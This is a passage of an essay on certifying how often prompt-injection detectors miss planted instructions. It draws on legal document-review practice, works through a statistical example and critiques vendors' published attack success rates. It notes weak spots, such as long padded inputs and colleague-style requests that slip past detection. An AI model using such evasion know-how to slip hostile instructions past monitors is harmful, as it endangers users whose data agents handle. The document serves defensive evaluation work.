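A neutral party can help when neither side wants to show the other its material. The customer's traffic may contain private emails, and the vendor may want to protect its model and training data. An independent tester could see both under a confidentiality agreement, much as the lawyers in *Cerebras* can inspect proprietary prompts. The tester could also keep the planted instructions secret so that the vendor can't train on them. In *Deal Genius*, the parties fought bitterly over missing emails until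 the court appointed a special master, who worked out an order with them. Under that order, the plaintiff redid part of its production and tested for elusion, according to Sidley.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A court asks whether a party made a reasonable effort, so a careful search can be lawful even if it missed a lot. The Tax Court assumed this in *Dynamo*. An operator needs more than a vendor's reasonable effort, because a vendor can follow every good practice and still sell a detector that misses half of the attacks the operator receives.

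A missed injection can also do more harm than a missed document. Many missed documents repeat what the other side already has, and a party that finds a missing document can usually still hand it over. A single injection can make an agent forward a whole mailbox, and nobody can take the messages back. Recall of 80% might satisfy a court, but it would be poor protection even against attackers who do not adapt, because one injection in five would get through.

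Proportionality is also harder to apply to agents. In a lawsuit, the judge compares the cost of a better search with what is at stake between the parties, both of whom take part in the case. When an agent leaks a mailbox, much of the harm may fall on the people who wrote the emails, who had no part in choosing the detector or deciding how much testing to pay for.

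## Writing a certificate for a detector's miss rate

A vendor and a customer who agree on a test in advance still need a certificate that records the test and its result. It should contain enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test and see whether the result has changed, which a bare statement that a detector "catches 98% of prompt injections" does not.

### What the certificate has to state

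Each item below closes a loophole:

| What to state | How a weak detector could pass without it |
|---|---|
| Detector version, settings and threshold | The vendor tests a slow, strict version and sells a fast, lenient one. |
| Unit of counting | False alarms on harmless segments count as catches of the whole input. |
| Stages covered | The figure describes the first filter, and a later check clears some of what it caught. |
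| Input lengths | All the test inputs are short. |
| Attack families and their weights | Blunt attacks fill most of the test and hide a family that the detector almost always misses. |
| Labelling rule | Reviewers count only obvious attacks, so the subtle ones it misses never enter the total. |
| False positive rate | The detector flags nearly everything. |
| Number of independent injections and confidence level | Catching 10 out of 10 appears as 100%, although recall could be 74%. |
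| Who drew the sample | The vendor picks instructions that its detector catches, or runs several tests and shows the best. |
| Expiry date | The vendor keeps quoting the figure after attackers have changed their methods. |

Testers can misreport settings by accident. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic corrects a mistake in its earlier cards. Gray Swan, the security company that ran some of the tests, had labelled certain runs "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without reasoning first. The models had been reasoning, because a default setting had changed and the testers had not set that option explicitly.

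The unit of counting can greatly change a result. In one test of Anthropic's browser extension, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and the published rate was the percentage of all attacks that succeeded. If exactly one attempt succeeded in each environment, the rate would be 1% of attempts but 100% of environments. VentureBeat reports several figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from a single system card, and a salesperson could truthfully quote any of them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

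Courts have confused the recall of one stage with the recall of the whole process. Grossman and Cormack describe a lawsuit over hip implants in which the court concluded that the review had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". The keyword search alone had an estimated recall of about 60%, so the recall of the whole review must have been lower.

### An example with three length bands

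Suppose a company wants a certificate for the detector that screens everything its email agent reads. It hires an outside tester, who writes 600 separate instructions and plants each one in a short, a medium and a long input. Before the test, they agree on everything in the table above and set a threshold for each length band using inputs outside the test.

The detector misses 3 of the short inputs, 24 of the medium ones and 90 of the long ones:

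| Length in tokens | Caught | Recall | 95% lower bound, one claim | 95% lower bound, three claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 597 of 600 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 2,000 to 20,000 | 576 of 600 | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| 20,000 to 200,000 | 510 of 600 | 85.0% | 82.3% | 81.6% |

These are exact (Clopper-Pearson) bounds, rounded down. Each bound in the fourth column has a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the three is too high could reach 15%. The last column divides the 5% among the three bounds, 1.67% each. This works even though the same 600 instructions appear in every band, because it doesn't assume that the three results are independent. If the certificate gave only the lowest bound, it could use the unadjusted 82.3%.

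The adjustment lowers the bound by less than one percentage point in any band. A bigger test would not help much either. With 6,000 plants and the same 15% missed, the bound for long inputs would rise only to about 84%, because the detector itself is worse at long inputs.

The company's traffic is 70% short inputs, 25% medium and 5% long. If attacks follow the same pattern, overall recall is

0.70 × 99.5% + 0.25 × 96% + 0.05 × 85% = 97.9%.

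That average is correct, but it barely reflects how the detector performs on long inputs. If the detector had missed all 600 instructions in the long band, the average would still be 93.7%. An attacker who pads an email from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 raises the chance of getting past the detector from about 0.5% to about 15%. The certificate should therefore report the miss rate for each of the three bands first.

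The 15% miss rate in the long band is also an average across families of instructions. Suppose the 600 instructions include 100 from each of six families, and 45 of the 90 misses in long inputs are requests worded like a note from a colleague. Recall on that family in long inputs is then 55%, with a 95% lower bound of 46%. A company whose agent reads long email threads would probably care more about this number than any other in the test.

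### False alarms and live traffic

To measure false alarms, the tester runs the detector on 2,000 random live inputs from each of the three bands. At one injection per 100,000 inputs, these 6,000 will almost certainly contain none, so the tester can treat them all as harmless and have people read only the flagged ones. In this example, the detector flags 10 inputs in each band, and all 30 turn out to be false alarms. With the same adjustment for three claims, the false positive rate is below 1% in every band.

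The planted injections can't reveal a type of attack that the tester didn't think of, so reviewers also have to read live traffic that the detector let through. They draw 1,000 inputs at random from the two million unflagged ones in October and find no injections, which means that at most 0.3% of the unflagged inputs contain one.

As usual with rare injections, this is a weak bound on recall. If the detector caught 120 real injections in October, its recall could be as low as 2%. The sample does provide a check on the list of families. If more than 0.3% of unflagged inputs contained some unlisted kind of attack, the reviewers would probably have seen one. The check is weaker for long inputs, because only about 50 of the 1,000 are long. Even if none of those 50 contains an injection, almost 6% of all long unflagged inputs could.

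Reading the sample is also slow. With average lengths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens in the three bands, it takes about 410 hours, including 250 for the 50 long inputs.

Since a random sample of unflagged inputs will rarely contain a hidden instruction, the reviewers also read the 500 unflagged inputs that a separate language-model judge ranked as most suspicious. Two of these contain instructions hidden in spreadsheet comments, where the tester had planted none. The company can either have the tester plant instructions in spreadsheet comments and repeat the test, or exclude spreadsheet comments from the certificate. It can't add these two misses to the recall estimate, because the judge's selection isn't a random sample.

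### The certificate in plain words

If the company excludes spreadsheet comments, the certificate could read like this:

> This certificate covers version 4.2 of the detector alone, without any later check, at thresholds of 0.90 for short inputs (up to 2,000 tokens), 0.97 for medium inputs (up to 20,000) and 0.995 for long inputs (up to 200,000). An input is one email, attachment or web page, converted to plain text. It counts as an injection if it contains an instruction that the user did not authorise, and the detector catches it by flagging any part of it. In November 2026, an outside tester planted 600 separately written instructions, 100 from each of six listed families, in inputs of each length. The vendor did not see them. With 95% confidence in all three figures together, the detector misses at most 1.6% of instructions like these in short inputs, 6.1% in medium inputs and 18.4% in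 long inputs. It did worst on requests worded like a colleague's note in long inputs, missing 45 of 100. With 95% confidence, it flags fewer than 1% of harmless inputs of each length. Reviewers read 1,000 random inputs that the detector had let through in October 2026 and found no injections. Among 500 others that a separate judge had ranked as suspicious, they found two, both in spreadsheet comments. This certificate does not cover spreadsheet comments, inputs longer than 200,000 tokens, or attackers who adapt to the detector. It expires on February 28, 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the detector, its thresholds or the format of the inputs, or publishes an attack that defeats it.

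The reader can see that long inputs are the problem. The company might then have the agent ask for permission before acting on any input longer than 20,000 tokens, which would affect 5% of inputs.

The miss rates in the certificate depend on the 600 instructions being independent. If the tester had made them from 60 templates, with a correlation of 0.3 between instructions from the same template, they would count as about 162 independent instructions, and the recall bound for long inputs would be about 78% instead of 81.6%.

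Renewing the certificate every three months would take about one person's full working time. Reading the inputs takes 410 hours, and writing 600 instructions takes another 100 if each takes ten minutes. A vendor could share one planted test among many customers, but each customer's traffic would have to be read separately. A small company might reasonably read 300 inputs instead of 1,000 and accept a limit of 1% instead of 0.3%.

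### What developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed results on prompt injection, but mostly as attack success rates, which do not measure a detector's recall. For its coding tests, Anthropic gives the rate with and without its injection probes, which is more informative than a single figure. The last column here is calculated from the other two:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without probes | With probes | Change |
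|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | −78% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | −75% |
| Opus 5 with thinking | 2.68% | 0.39% | −85% |
| Opus 5 without thinking | 3.61% | 0.42% | −88% |
| Sonnet 5 with thinking | 0.3% | 0.09% | −70% |
| Sonnet 5 without thinking | 0.15% | 0.20% | +33% |

The 78% drop in the first row reflects only attacks that would have worked on the model. The probes' recall over all attacks could be higher or lower, because they may catch more or fewer of those that the model resists anyway. The attacker may also have sent different text in the two runs. In the last row, 0.15% and 0.20% correspond to 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 attempts (200 on each of 40 scenarios), a difference that could easily be chance. The table also doesn't give the probes' false positive rate, so it can't show how many false alarms came with the improvement.

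Anthropic's card also has results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on the first attempt 0.1% of the time and within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. As with the length bands, the average hides the weakest area. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. Gray Swan ran the benchmark without safeguards specific to prompt injection, so these results don't measure how well the probes work.

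The card gives enough counts to calculate an interval for the attack success rate on this benchmark. Five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.16% if we treat the runs as independent. Many runs share a scenario, so the real interval is wider.

A certificate has to identify the attacks used, as a comparison of two editions of the benchmark shows. According to The Decoder, when Anthropic released Opus 5, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against that model and 2.8% of the time against Fable 5. In the later card, the rates for the same two models are 4.8% and 6.5%. The benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then, which is probably the main reason for the increase, though the later tests also let an older model answer some requests. Someone who saw only the two numbers for Opus 5 might think the model had become less safe.

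The Decoder also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. This is a good result, and the usual bound puts the true success rate for scenarios like these at no more than 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Reporting that bound would be more useful than reporting "zero".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "defender success rate", the share of queries in which the model withstands an attack. For indirect injections it rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At the higher rate, an attacker would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if the attempts were independent. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for a set of jailbreak tests, but its text about injections gives neither an interval nor a sample size. An attacker model not used in training wrote half of the jailbreak prompts. The card's description of the injection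 test mentions no such precaution, and OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing. The improvement may therefore be smaller against other kinds of attack.

A certificate for one model doesn't apply to another with a similar name. The following month, OpenAI reported a defense rate of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the test was the same, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra.

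None of these results gives a figure by input length, so a customer can't tell whether they hold for an email of 200 words or a repository of 200,000. The way results are presented can also obscure a decline. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, describes an outside analysis of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. According to the analysis, the card reported this quietly, under a reassuring headline, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. A certificate with a fixed layout would make a decline harder to overlook, because the worse number would appear in the same place as the previous one.

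Three months may be too long for a certificate to last, because new models can appear within weeks of each other. The Astra card appeared on September 3, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 appeared on September 22, three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. By November 11 Anthropic had also published one for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A detector that runs separately from the agent can keep its certificate when the agent's model changes, as long as the detector's inputs stay the same, but a probe that reads the model's hidden states needs retraining and a new test for each new model.

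### What the law asks for

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to legally requiring such a certificate. High-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's behavior, which covers prompt injection. But the article doesn't set a minimum recall or require a confidence bound, so a provider could presumably declare an average with no interval.

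Most of these duties do not apply yet. Robinson (2026), in *When the agent becomes a witness*, explains that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, postponed the act's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The same dates should apply to Article 15, which is in the same part of the act as the main record-keeping rule. Annex III includes software that screens job applications, where hidden prompts are already common. An ordinary email assistant would usually not count as high-risk.

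The record-keeping duties matter for a certificate because reviewers can sample unflagged traffic only if the company has kept it. Robinson notes that companies using a high-risk system will have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, long enough to cover a three-month certificate and the test for the next one. But a log might record only that the agent opened an email at a certain time. To draw the sample in the example, the company would have to store the text itself, or at least a way of retrieving it exactly as the detector received it. Storing the text creates a privacy risk, since it would include other people's emails. An international standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, entered its final draft ballot in August.

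Legal document review went for a long time without an official certificate. Grossman and Cormack wrote in 2020 that a recognized body would ideally certify both review tools and the protocols for validating them, but that no organization had taken this on. Lawyers had to judge the tools themselves, and some vendors relabelled old products as technology-assisted review (TAR) and cited favourable research on other companies' methods. A buyer of an injection detector can guard against such claims by putting the certificate's terms in the contract, including the right to a refund or a retrained detector if an outside test shows a higher miss rate than the vendor stated.
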